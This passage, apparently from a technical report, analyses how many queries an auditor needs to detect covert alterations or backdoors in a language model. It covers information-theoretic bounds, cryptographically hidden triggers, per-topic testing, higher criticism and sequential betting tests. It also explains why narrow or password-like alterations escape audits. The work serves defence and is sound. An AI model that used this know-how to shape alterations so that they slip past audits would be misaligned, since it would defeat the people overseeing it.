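The KL divergence here is an average over the base model's answers. The table shows the minimum number of queries for a summed error of 0.25 with 1,000 equally likely topics of equal size. The last column applies to a scored behavior that rises from 5% to 5% plus *t* on the altered topic.

| On-topic distance *t* | Random prompts, any base rate | Chosen prompts, any base rate | Chosen prompts, *b* = 0.05 |
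|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 14,000 | 7,500 | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 69,000 | 38,000 | 330,000 |

In the last column, the count grows roughly with the square of 1/*t* once the effect is small. For a large effect it is only 1,900, far below the 3 million that pooled totals require, so this bound does not rule out a more efficient test that keeps the topics separate. With many topics, however, some unaltered one will look unusual by chance. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, scanning every candidate for the largest deviation multiplies the number of queries by log *K*, but the paper does not claim that every test needs this extra factor.

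### Bounds on estimated risk

Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* uses similar arguments for a different task, estimating a model's risk in real use. Risk here means average harm per prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hidden condition makes the model behave worse and is rarer in testing than in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested almost entirely on dry roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

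Let *s* be the share of test prompts that meet the condition, *u* the share in real use, and *L* the extra harm when the condition holds. The passive theorem, for *n* random test prompts, puts the worst-case expected error of any risk estimate at no less than

(*uL*/4) × (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If *s* is 0.001, *u* is 0.2 and *L* is 1, the altered model's risk is 20 percentage points higher than the safe model's. After 100 test prompts, any estimate of a model's risk has an expected error of at least 4.5 points for one of the two models.

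The theorem assumes that the two models answer identically whenever the condition does not hold. It also assumes that their answers always differ when it does, but the proof does not need this second assumption, which only makes the evaluator's task easier. The constant could be 1/2 instead of 1/4, because any estimate's errors relative to the two true risks add up to at least the gap between them. This would double the bound in the example to 9 points, which is nearly the best possible, since an evaluator who always guessed the midpoint would be wrong by 10 points.

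The adaptive theorem lets the evaluator choose every prompt. Srivastava assigns prompts to the hidden condition pseudorandomly, so that each new prompt meets it with probability *s* whatever the evaluator has learned. The resulting bound is

(*sL*/4) × (1 − *ns*)

This result is much weaker because *s* has replaced *u*. On average, a condition scattered at random over all prompts is as rare in real use as in testing. With *s* = 0.001 and *L* = 1, the error that the theorem guarantees is at most 0.00025, and an evaluator who reported the safe model's risk would be wrong by only about 0.001 on average.

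The theorem also needs the unstated assumption that real-world prompts are spread over many different inputs. If every user sent the same prompt, an evaluator who tested that prompt would know the risk exactly, contrary to the bound. A supporting lemma is more useful for detection and does not need this assumption. It shows that the chance of meeting the hidden condition at least once in *n* adaptive queries is at most *ns*. By the argument above, any test's errors therefore sum to at least 1 − *ns*, which is the bound for *K* topics with *K* = 1/*s*.

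An extension to weaker effects assumes that the on-topic distance is at least some value *c*, but its proof requires the distance to be at most *c*. The adaptive version in that proof also falls to zero when *c* = 1, where it should agree with the main theorem. For weaker effects under random sampling, (1 − *st*)ⁿ follows directly from Le Cam's method and avoids the problem.

### Limits on computation

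The bounds so far concern information, so a defender can overcome them with enough queries. Limited computing power may also prevent detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor so that finding it would require breaking standard cryptography. Srivastava proves a related result for triggers that only the deployment environment can produce. An evaluator with realistic computing power and no access to the secret does essentially no better than guessing.

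Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions that researchers widely accept but have not proved. They also concern triggers that work like passwords. A model altered to mislead ordinary users about a politician must respond to prompts those users write, and a defender can write such prompts too. Srivastava notes that the constructions are worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models contain anything similar.

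### Not knowing what the changed behavior looks like

A defender who does not know which behavior to score can sort answers into *m* kinds and test whether the two models produce all the kinds at the same rates. Computer scientists call this closeness testing. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the number of samples needed to be right two-thirds of the time is, up to a constant factor,

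max( *m*^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), *m*^(1/2) / ε² )

where ε is twice the total variation distance between the two distributions. Their test attains this count, and they proved that no test can do better by more than a constant factor.

The test counts how often each kind of answer occurs in the two samples, X times for the base model and Y times for the suspect. It then adds up

((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

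over all kinds that occur. If the models are identical, each answer of a given kind is equally likely to have come from either model, like the flip of a fair coin. The squared difference then averages X + Y, so each term averages zero. A real difference pushes the total above zero, and the test reports one when the total is large compared with the square root of the sample size.

How much the number of samples grows with the number of kinds of answer depends on the size of the difference. If the defender knows the topic and the answers there differ by *t* = 0.5, then ε = 1 and the first term of the formula dominates. Going from 100 kinds of answer to 10,000 then multiplies the number of samples by about 22. If the defender instead pools answers to random prompts in the running example, ε is only 0.001 and the second term dominates. The same increase in kinds then multiplies the number of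 samples by 10, but far more samples are needed to begin with because of the factor 1/ε², which is a million.

Detecting a difference takes fewer samples than measuring it. Learning a distribution over *m* kinds to the same accuracy ε takes about *m*/ε² samples, but the test can work before the defender has seen most of the kinds.

A defender who can query the base model freely may need fewer answers from the other model. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, explain that only the *m*^(1/2) / ε² term remains if the base distribution is known or the base sample contains at least *m* answers. Testing is hardest when all kinds of answer are about equally common and much easier when a few kinds account for most answers. In their simulations with 200 answers per model and 400 kinds, not knowing the base distribution caused a clear loss of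 power when the kinds were equally common, but a negligible loss when their frequencies followed a power law.

A larger base sample does not help every test. When Balakrishnan and Wasserman increased one sample to 2,000 answers and left the other at 200, a statistic like the one above could perform worse. Adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies worked about as well as a test that was given the base distribution.

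Making a test more certain takes relatively few extra queries. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) derives a sample size in which the part that grows with *m* scales with only the square root or cube root of log(1/error). Cutting the error probability from 10% to 0.1% therefore multiplies that part by at most about 1.7.

These are again worst-case results with unspecified constants, so they show how the number of queries grows but not exactly how many a defender needs.

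### If off-topic answers are not identical

Le Cam's bound and the adaptive bounds assume that the alteration leaves the distribution of answers to every off-topic query exactly unchanged. For ordinary software this can be true. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked software tools used by AI agents by comparing their responses with trusted ones recorded earlier. With 64 or more random probes, an exact comparison rejected every replacement tool whose changes the stored probes could reach. Two other replacements matched the original on every stored probe, so they passed no matter how many probes the test used.

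A language model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so training it on one topic may slightly change its answers elsewhere. Even small changes of this kind can greatly lower the minimum number of queries. If off-topic answers differ by a total variation distance of *r*, one query can separate the models by up to *st* + (1 − *s*)*r*. In the running example, *r* = 0.001 lowers the minimum from 2,772 queries to 924, and *r* = 0.05 lowers it to 27. The bound then no longer rules out detection with so few queries, but 27 may not be enough, because a test would still have to distinguish the small changes from normal variation.

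### What a defender gains from knowing which topics are likely

The remaining assumption is that the topic is the worst possible one, or equally likely to be any of *K*. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines a case in which the auditor knows nothing about which alterations are plausible. The auditor queries a platform's yes-or-no classifier to check whether it treats two groups equally. After the audit, the platform may replace the classifier with any other that gives the same answers to the audited queries. The auditor wants to limit how much the gap between the groups' approval rates could then change.

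If the platform's classifier could be any function at all, the range of gaps still open to the platform is

2 − (fraction of group 1 queried + fraction of group 2 queried)

Querying 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. The formula depends only on the number of queries in each group, so selecting queries carefully does no better than drawing them at random in the right proportions. The auditor cannot infer the answer to one query from the answer to any other. The same limit applies when the auditor does not know what kind of model the platform uses, so Godinot and colleagues conclude that this knowledge is necessary, but not sufficient, for doing better than random sampling.

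Experiments tested this on three datasets about students, criminal defendants and incomes, using four types of model with 500 settings in all and querying 10% of each dataset. More flexible models left the platform more freedom. On the student and income data, the most flexible models left the platform almost the full range of 2.

Unlike the defender's setting, this one has no base model and no language model, and the platform can cheat after the audit. But the same reasoning applies to the defender. Choosing prompts helps only if the defender knows something about how prompts are related or which alterations are more likely. For example, a defender who expects an altered model to praise a politician in answer to many different questions can treat those questions as one topic. That grouping would be useless if the alteration could affect any arbitrary set of prompts.

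Knowing which topics are likely can reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose there are 1,000 possible topics, but the defender has good reason to put 80% of the probability on 20 of them. If the base rate is zero and *d* is 0.5, asking four questions about each of the 20 gives a 75% chance of seeing the difference at least once (0.8 × 15/16). That takes 80 queries, compared with 2,000 for the same chance when all the topics are equally likely.

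This is consistent with the lower bounds because the 75% is an average over the defender's beliefs, and the chance of catching an alteration on one of the other 980 topics is zero. Such beliefs would probably have worked for detecting the February change to Grok, which concerned obvious subjects to test, but would have been much less useful for detecting the July change.

A tamperer who knows the defender's list can also choose a topic that is not on it. The defender can guard against this by choosing topics at random and keeping the choice secret. If the defender chooses *n* of *K* topics this way, any topic the tamperer picks has probability *n*/*K* of being among them, the most that the adaptive bound allows. A defender who is unsure whether the tamperer knows the list could use some queries on the likely topics and the rest on a random selection of the others.

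## Splitting the budget across many topics

When a defender pools all the answers, results from hundreds of ordinary topics obscure those from the altered one. Comparing the two models on each topic separately avoids this. In the running example, with *s* = 0.001, *d* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.05, it lowers the number of queries per model from 3 million to about 28,000.

### One test per topic

Suppose the defender divides the prompts into *K* = 1,000 topics of equal size, one of which is exactly the altered topic. The defender sends each model the same number of prompts on every topic and runs one test per topic. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 topics would look altered even if the models were identical.

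The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each topic gets a rate of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and the chance of even one false alarm is at most the sum of these rates, 5%. The stricter rate raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 4.06. For 80% power, the defender then needs

(4.06 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.2475) / 0.5² ≈ 28

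prompts per topic, where 0.0475 and 0.2475 are the variances of one scored answer from the base model and from the suspect model on the altered topic. The normal curve is again too optimistic for such small samples. Fisher's exact test has only 48% power with 28 prompts per topic, and reaches 82% with 38. A more cautious count is therefore 38,000 queries per model.

The correction costs little because large chance deviations are so rare. Testing 1,000 topics instead of one only doubles the threshold. In general, the square of the threshold grows roughly in proportion to log *K*, so the total number of queries per model grows like

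*K* log *K* / *d*²

Since *K* = 1/*s* here, this count grows almost linearly in 1/*s*, while the pooled count grows quadratically. Both counts are still quadratic in 1/*d* when the effect is small.

| Number of topics *K* | On-topic effect *d* | Prompts per topic | Queries per model, topics separate | Queries per model, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 22 | 2,200 | 31,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 330 | 33,000 | 750,000 |
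| 1,000 | 0.5 | 28 | 28,000 | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 420 | 420,000 | 75 million |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 34 | 340,000 | 300 million |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 510 | 5.1 million | 7.5 billion |

If the base model never shows the behavior, splitting the budget across topics doesn't reduce the number of queries needed. A single occurrence on any topic proves that the models differ, and six prompts on each of 1,000 topics add up to the same 6,000 queries as before.

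Most of the saving comes from analyzing the results by topic rather than from choosing the prompts by topic. If the topics are equally common, 28,000 random prompts include about 28 on each, and the defender could sort them by topic afterwards. Choosing the prompts by topic matters when the altered topic is rare in the pool. A topic that accounts for one in 100,000 prompts would probably not appear in a random sample of 28,000, but it gets its full 28 prompts if it is on the defender's list.

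### Why one answer per topic is not enough

Spreading the budget as widely as possible, with one question on each of 28,000 very narrow topics, would lose the whole advantage of splitting it. Suppose each topic is equally likely to be the altered one, and the suspect model gives one yes-or-no answer on each. For a given total number of yeses, every arrangement of them across the topics is then equally likely, whether or not somebody altered the model. The arrangement therefore doesn't help the defender detect a change, and only the pooled rate is useful.

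Repeated answers help because yeses cluster on the altered topic. Suppose the defender knows that the base rate is 5% on every topic. With two answers per topic, an unaltered topic gives two yeses with probability 0.0025 and the altered one with probability 0.30. Among 1,000 topics, the defender expects 2.5 topics with two yeses from an unaltered model and 2.8 from the altered one, a hardly usable difference. With 13 answers per topic, an unaltered topic gives six or more yeses about one time in 50,000, and the altered topic does so 82% of the time.

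*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that *t* answers from each of many yes-or-no sources are enough to estimate the first *t* moments of their underlying rates. One answer per source provides only the first moment, which is the mean. A second answer from each source adds the second moment, which shows how much the rates vary between sources.

Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2013), in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression*, proved how many answers are necessary when a few of *K* groups shift up or down from a base rate of one half. With one answer per group, no test works at any effect size. If fewer than about √*K* groups shift, every test also fails when the number of answers per group is far below log *K*, because some unaltered groups produce perfect runs by luck. For example, with ten answers on each of 1,000 topics, about one unaltered topic will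 get ten yeses, so even an altered topic where every answer is yes does not stand out.

The defender's case is easier for two reasons. First, if an alteration pushes the behavior in one direction, it also shifts the pooled rate, so collecting one answer per topic is inefficient but still useful. Second, with a base rate of 5%, three yeses in a row have only a 1 in 8,000 probability of happening by chance, so much shorter runs can be informative.

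Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, describe the same choice between breadth and depth with a bag of coins, a fraction *s* of which have a higher chance of heads. The player wants to find one of these coins with as few flips as possible. Flipping each coin a small fixed number of times takes about 1/*s* times as many flips as the best methods. If the player knows the two kinds of coin and flips each coin often enough, the total is at most a constant times

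log(1/(*s* × error probability)) / (*sd*²)

This is the same growth as in the test with separate topics. If the player does not know the two rates and flips each coin only a few times, the number of coins needed can grow with the square of 1/(*sd*²). A defender is better off than this player because the base model shows what an unaltered topic looks like.

### How weak a difference can be

The Bonferroni test detects an alteration when at least one topic shows a very large difference. It can miss an alteration that affects several of the defender's topics, each too weakly to cross the threshold. Statisticians study this problem as sparse mixture detection.

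In the standard model, each topic yields one test score. Scores of unaltered topics follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model has been altered, a fraction *K*^(−*a*) of the scores, or *K*^(1−*a*) topics, have a higher mean,

√(2*r* log *K*)

Here *a* measures how rare the altered topics are and *r* how strongly they are altered. With 1,000 topics, *a* = 1 means one altered topic, *a* = 0.75 about six, and *a* = 0.5 about 32. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, give the smallest detectable strength, building on earlier work by Yuri Ingster:

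- *r* = *a* − 1/2, for *a* from 1/2 to 3/4
- *r* = (1 − √(1 − *a*))², for *a* from 3/4 to 1

As *K* grows, every test fails below this boundary, and above it some test has error rates that both approach zero.

The formula for very rare alterations follows from looking only at the largest score. Among *K* unaltered scores, the largest is close to √(2 log *K*). The largest of the *K*^(1−*a*) altered scores lies about √(2(1 − *a*) log *K*) above their mean. It exceeds the unaltered scores if √*r* + √(1 − *a*) is greater than 1, which gives the second formula. If only one topic is altered, its score is usually close to its mean, so detection needs *r* = 1.

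With more altered topics, the defender can do better by counting how many scores exceed a lower threshold, √(2*q* log *K*). Ignoring slowly changing factors, about *K*^(1−*q*) unaltered scores exceed it, with random variation of about *K*^((1−*q*)/2). The altered topics add about *K*^(1−*a*−(√*q*−√*r*)²) to the count. The best threshold is twice the mean of the altered scores, or *q* = 4*r*, and the altered topics then add more than the random variation when *r* > *a* − 1/2. Most altered topics fall short of this threshold, but it works best because unaltered scores become rare much faster than altered ones as the threshold rises toward it.

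To convert strength into prompts, let *V* be the sum of the two models' variances for one scored answer. A topic with *t* prompts per model has a mean score of *d*√(*t*/*V*). Setting this equal to √(2*r* log *K*) gives

prompts per topic = 2*r* log *K* × *V* / *d*²

The next table applies this to a weak effect, a rise from 5% to 7% (*d* = 0.02), with 1,000 topics.

| Altered topics | *a* | Prompts per topic at the boundary | Prompts per topic if the test uses only the largest score |
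|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 550 | 620 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 260 | 450 |

These thresholds are for very large *K*, and real tests need more prompts. For one altered topic, the Bonferroni test needs about 6,700 prompts per topic for 80% power, 1.7 times the boundary value. The gap can be much larger when many topics are weakly altered. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected signal for *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.05, which is on the detectable side of the boundary. Even with ten billion scores, the signal was 2.3 standard deviations, less than the maximum of about 2.5 that their statistic typically reaches by chance.

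Stoepker, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams*, note that a simple test of the sum of all scores is optimal when *a* is below 1/2, which means that more than about 32 of 1,000 topics are altered. Pooling the scores this way is a poor choice when the alteration is narrow.

The model also assumes that every altered topic shifts by the same amount. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, drop this assumption and show that if the shifts vary randomly around a common scale, the largest possible shift determines the boundary. They trace the subject to a problem Roland Dobrushin studied in radiolocation, in which exactly one of many channels carries a signal. A defender looking for one altered topic faces much the same problem. In Dobrushin's problem, the signal has to grow at least logarithmically with the number of channels to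 remain detectable.

### Higher criticism

The best threshold for counting large scores depends on *r*, which the defender does not know. Higher criticism avoids this problem by trying many thresholds. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, even though chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself significant. Donoho and Jin extended the idea from the 5% level to a range of levels.

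Suppose a defender tests 20 topics. The five smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.007, 0.011, 0.016 and 0.020, and the other 15 are evenly spread between 0.18 and 0.97. The Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so no topic is significant by itself. Higher criticism proceeds as follows.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. At each p-value *p*, count how many of the *K* p-values are no larger than *p*, and compare this with the *Kp* expected by chance.
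3. Divide the excess by its standard deviation, √(*Kp*(1 − *p*)).
4. Take the largest result, usually searching only the smaller half of the p-values or fewer.

| p-value | Topics at or below it | Expected by chance | Standardized excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1 | 0.08 | 3.3 |
| 0.007 | 2 | 0.14 | 5.0 |
| 0.011 | 3 | 0.22 | 6.0 |
| 0.016 | 4 | 0.32 | 6.6 |
| 0.020 | 5 | 0.40 | 7.3 |
| 0.18 | 6 | 3.60 | 1.4 |

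The statistic is 7.3. A normal table would greatly overstate the evidence, because the statistic is the largest of several values and the expected counts are far too small for the normal curve. If all 20 p-values were due to chance, a statistic this large would occur about 2% of the time, which is enough to report a difference at the 5% level. The smallest p-value, 0.004, would not be enough alone, because 20 unaltered topics produce one that small or smaller 7.7% of the time.

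Most of that 2% comes from cases where a single p-value happens to be extremely small. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a variant that ignores p-values below 1/*K*. This variant suits large numbers of topics, but with 20 topics it would discard all five of the interesting results.

Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism detects any difference above the boundary without knowing *a* or *r*. It outperforms the largest score only when *a* < 3/4, which means more than about six altered topics out of 1,000. Even then the gain can be small. With 12 altered topics, it lowers the theoretical requirement from 620 prompts per topic to 550. With one altered topic it has no advantage, and the Bonferroni test is simpler and also identifies the topic.

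Several other standard methods do worse. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of all the p-values, fails in the sparse case because the unaltered topics dominate the sum. Procedures that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported topics, have the same boundary as the largest score. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) found that the t-test and the sign test are far from optimal when effects are sparse. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) found that the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has no power in that case.

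A positive result from higher criticism means that more topics appear to differ than chance would explain, but it doesn't show which ones. The topics with p-values up to the point where the statistic reaches its maximum, five in the example, give the defender a short list to examine with fresh prompts. In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) describe using the statistic in a related way, to select the few useful features from a large collection.

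A defender who scores several behaviors on each topic can calculate a p-value for every combination of topic and behavior, then correct for the larger number of tests. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) extends the detection boundary to several measurements per topic, but its test uses the likelihood ratio of each topic's measurements under the altered and unaltered distributions. A defender who does not know what the alteration does cannot calculate that ratio.

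### When the base rates are unknown

The simplest theory assumes that the defender knows how unaltered topics behave. In practice, the defender has to estimate the base rate, which may differ from topic to topic.

Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, study a problem very close to the defender's. They compare two tables of counts over the same large set of categories, such as how often two authors use each word, to test whether the tables differ in a few unknown categories. For the defender, the categories are topics and the counts are flagged answers from each model. The method needs no base rates, because if the models are identical and receive the same number of prompts on a topic, each flagged answer is equally likely to have come from either one. An exact binomial test with probability 1/2 turns each pair of counts into a p-value, and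 higher criticism combines the p-values.

When the counts are large compared with log *K*, the required strength *r* is exactly twice what it is when the base rates are known, because both counts now vary by chance. The earlier conversion into prompts already accounts for this doubling, since *V* includes both models' variances. Donoho and Kipnis report that no test based on the same p-values can do better in this case.

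Small counts are different, and the running example has small counts. With 28 prompts and a base rate of 5%, the defender expects 1.4 flagged answers from the base model, which is less than log 1,000, or about 7. Suppose the base model gives no flagged answers on a topic and the suspect model gives ten. If the two models behaved the same on that topic, the chance that all ten would come from the suspect model is 1 in 1,024, and one result that unlikely would be no surprise among 1,000 unaltered topics. One or two flagged answers would have convinced a defender who knew that the base rate was nearly zero. In the exact calculations for the running example, knowing the base rates reduces the requirement from 38 prompts per topic for each model to 13 per topic for the suspect model alone.

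With small counts, higher criticism also outperforms the smallest p-value for almost any number of altered topics above one, although Donoho and Kipnis suspect that some other test would do even better. Their p-values are calculated separately for each topic, without using the evidence from the other 999 topics about how common flagged answers normally are.

Extra queries to the base model help. If the defender sends it ten times as many prompts as the suspect model, a flagged answer on an unaltered topic comes from the suspect model with probability 1/11. The probability that three flagged answers all come from the suspect model is then 1/1,331, about the same as for ten flagged answers before. With a large enough base sample, the boundary for known rates applies again.

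Another way to avoid the doubling is to assume that all unaltered topics behave alike. Huang compares a set of scores from an unaltered source with a second set that may contain a few shifted scores. He proves that a two-sample form of higher criticism reaches the same boundary as when the unaltered distribution is known. Pooling the unaltered scores gives an estimate of that distribution, so the noise in any one score matters little.

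Stoepker and colleagues need no base sample. They shuffle all the observations among the topics many times, recalculate the statistic each time, and check whether the real value is unusually large. This controls the false-alarm rate exactly, without a formula for the noise. It cannot work with one observation per topic, because shuffling then leaves the statistic unchanged. They studied how finely to space the thresholds in simulations of 1,000 series, 12 of them altered, with 48 observations each. They report that their test performs much like one that uses the true unaltered distribution, even when the series are very short.

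If the base rate of flagged answers varies by topic, applying either method to them directly could falsely indicate tampering. For example, a safety-trained model refuses more questions about explosives than about gardening. Shuffling within topics solves the problem. If the models are identical, swapping their answers to the same prompt changes nothing on average, so the defender can randomly decide whether to swap the answers to each prompt, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this a few thousand times. The result is valid whatever the base rates are, and the procedure works for both higher criticism and the largest difference.

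### Choosing the topics

All these savings depend on a partition that concentrates the alteration in a few topics. The 28,000 figure is for a perfect match between the partition and the alteration, which a defender who doesn't know the altered topic can get only by luck.

If the defender's topics are too broad, unaltered prompts dilute the effect. Suppose there are only 200 topics, and the alteration affects a fifth of the prompts in one of them. The effect within that topic falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the total rises to about 71,000 queries per model. Topics that are too narrow also require more queries, because each needs its own repeated sample. With 5,000 topics, five of which together make up the altered one, the defender needs roughly 86,000.

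The number of queries needed rises faster when the altered prompts are spread across several of the defender's topics. If they make up a quarter of the prompts in each of four topics, the effect within each is 0.125. The defender has four chances to notice it but still needs about 160 prompts per topic, or 160,000 per model. Stoepker and colleagues likewise note that their test keeps some power when only part of a series is anomalous. In the extreme case, the alteration affects the same small fraction of every topic, so the effect within each is only 0.0005, and the defender might as well pool the answers and send 3 million queries.

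A difference can easily be spread across every topic if it depends on something other than subject matter. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Sorting sessions by programming language or type of task would probably have spread the fault over every group, while sorting them by idle time would have isolated it. A defender may therefore want to divide the same prompts in several ways, for example by subject, language, length and apparent user identity.

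Testing extra partitions requires few additional prompts because they reuse the same answers and only increase the correction for multiple tests. Adding 100 broader groups and the overall total to the 1,000 topics increases the number of prompts needed per topic by about 1%. Using ten different partitions of 1,000 topics each would raise that number from 28 to 34. The sample must still contain enough prompts in each group, but the defender does not have to decide in advance which partition is right. Choosing the partition after seeing the answers, without correcting for the alternatives, would invalidate the false-alarm rate.

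The correction can treat topics unequally. A defender who considers 20 topics especially likely could give them half of the permitted 5% and divide the rest among the other 980. The likely topics would then need about 20 prompts each and the others about 30. The total hardly changes, because the other 980 topics account for nearly all of the prompts. A strong prior belief saves many queries only if the defender leaves other topics untested.

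If the altered topic is missing from the list, it gets no prompts, and the test reports a difference no more often than its false-alarm rate. If the list covers 90% of the topics that might have been altered, all equally likely, a test with 80% power on each has about 72% power overall. Adding a group of miscellaneous prompts gives some protection, but an alteration that affects one in 100 of them is as diluted there as in any other pool. If the effect on the affected prompts is 0.5, detecting it would take tens of thousands of prompts in that group alone.

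## Tests that adapt and stop early

The tests so far fix the number of queries, and how many go to each topic, before any answers arrive. A defender who reads the answers as they come in can stop once the evidence is strong enough, and can also direct the remaining queries toward topics that look suspicious. Stopping early saves about half of the queries at best, and redirecting them can save considerably more.

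### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Recomputing an ordinary p-value after every batch of queries and stopping when it falls below 5% produces false alarms more than 5% of the time, because every check is another chance for one. With ten checks, the false-alarm rate is about 19%. Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, which tracks how much more likely the answers are under one hypothesis than under the other.

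The test is easiest to understand as a series of bets. Suppose the defender knows the altered topic, knows that the base rate there is 5%, and suspects that the alteration has raised it to 55%. The defender starts with $1 and bets everything on each answer. A flagged answer is 11 times as likely at the higher rate (0.55 / 0.05), so it multiplies the money by 11. An unflagged answer multiplies it by 0.45 / 0.95, or about 0.47. If the model is unaltered, the bet is fair:

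0.05 × (0.55 / 0.05) + 0.95 × (0.45 / 0.95) = 1

If the first three answers are flagged, unflagged and flagged, the money goes from $1 to $11, then $5.21, then $57.

By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts with $1, makes only fair or unfavorable bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If every bettor who reached $20 quit and kept the money, the average bettor would end up with no more than $1, so at most one in 20 could have $20. A defender who reports a difference only on reaching $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter when the betting stops. To keep the rate at or below α, the defender waits until the $1 has grown to 1/α dollars.

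An e-process is a running total with this guarantee. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) defines it as a total that is never negative and never exceeds the money from some series of bets that are fair or unfavorable under the null hypothesis. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, which helps a defender who does not know the on-topic effect. For example, the defender could put 25 cents on each of four possible increases: 10, 20, 40 and 80 percentage points. The total is at least $20 once one of the four bets has grown 80-fold.

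When the model is altered and the defender bets on the correct rate, the logarithm of the money grows on average by the KL divergence per query. The expected number of queries is therefore about

log(1/α) / KL

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves a lower limit on the average number of queries for any test that has false-alarm rate α and is certain to detect the change eventually. The limit is log(1/α) divided by the KL divergence, which in the example is 3.0/0.98, or about 3 queries. The sequential test's exact average is 4.3, because the money usually overshoots its $20 target. Two flagged answers in a row, for instance, take it to $121. Stopping early saves little here, since a test with a fixed sample of five answers has 87% power, but the sequential test eventually catches every such alteration.

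### Early stopping does not cure dilution

On random prompts, the suspect model's rate is 5.05% instead of 55%, and the KL divergence per query falls to 0.0000026. The expected number of queries rises to about 1.1 million, even though the defender knows the base rate exactly. A one-sided, fixed-sample test that also uses the exact base rate needs about 1.2 million queries for 80% power.

The betting test also has no natural stopping point if the model is unaltered. Wald's test adds a lower boundary, at which the defender stops and reports no difference. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the boundaries are at about $16 and $0.21. The test then takes an average of about 720,000 queries if the model is altered and 510,000 if it is not. This is a useful reduction, but the count still grows with the square of 1/(*sd*).

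These averages also depend on guessing the size of the gap correctly. When the gap is small, a bet designed for twice its true size makes no money on average. Splitting the stake among several guesses avoids this but takes modestly more queries than a single correct guess.

### A betting test for changes in behavior

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test of this kind that needs no known base rate. It sends each prompt to both models, and an automatic scorer gives each answer a number between 0 and 1 for a behavior such as toxicity. The bettor's money is then multiplied by the betting score:

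(1 + φ(base model's score) − φ(suspect model's score)) / exp(tolerance)

Here φ is a small neural network trained on earlier batches to make the money grow as fast as possible. It is not trained on the current answers before the bet on them, so the bets make no profit on average if the models are identical. Its output stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so the money cannot become negative.

The tolerance is the largest difference between the two score distributions that the auditor is willing to accept. Dividing by exp(tolerance) charges the bettor a fee each round, which the bettor can recover on average only if the difference is larger than the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the test checks for any change in the distribution of scores.

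For the zero-tolerance experiments, Richter and colleagues used further training to remove the safety training of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and saved ten altered versions of each. They used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that models often continue with toxic text. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Versions that differed more took fewer samples to detect. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples.

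They also trained Llama 3 on five unrelated groups of tasks, which made its answers more toxic. The test flagged all five resulting models every time at low tolerances, but less often as the tolerance approached a model's actual distance from the original. In two settings where the tolerance exceeded the estimated distance, 3 of 24 tests still raised an alarm. That is 12.5%, above the permitted 5%, but a true rate of 5% would produce three or more alarms in 24 tests about 12% of the time. A separate test on translation quality distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger multilingual model in nearly all runs after 100 samples.

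These changes were much easier to find than a narrow one because the auditors chose the behavior in advance, the prompts were likely to elicit it, and the training affected answers to many of those prompts. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. In the running example, even a test that placed the best possible bets on the difference between two yes-or-no scores would have to send both models about 2.3 million random prompts on average.

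### Monitoring a live endpoint

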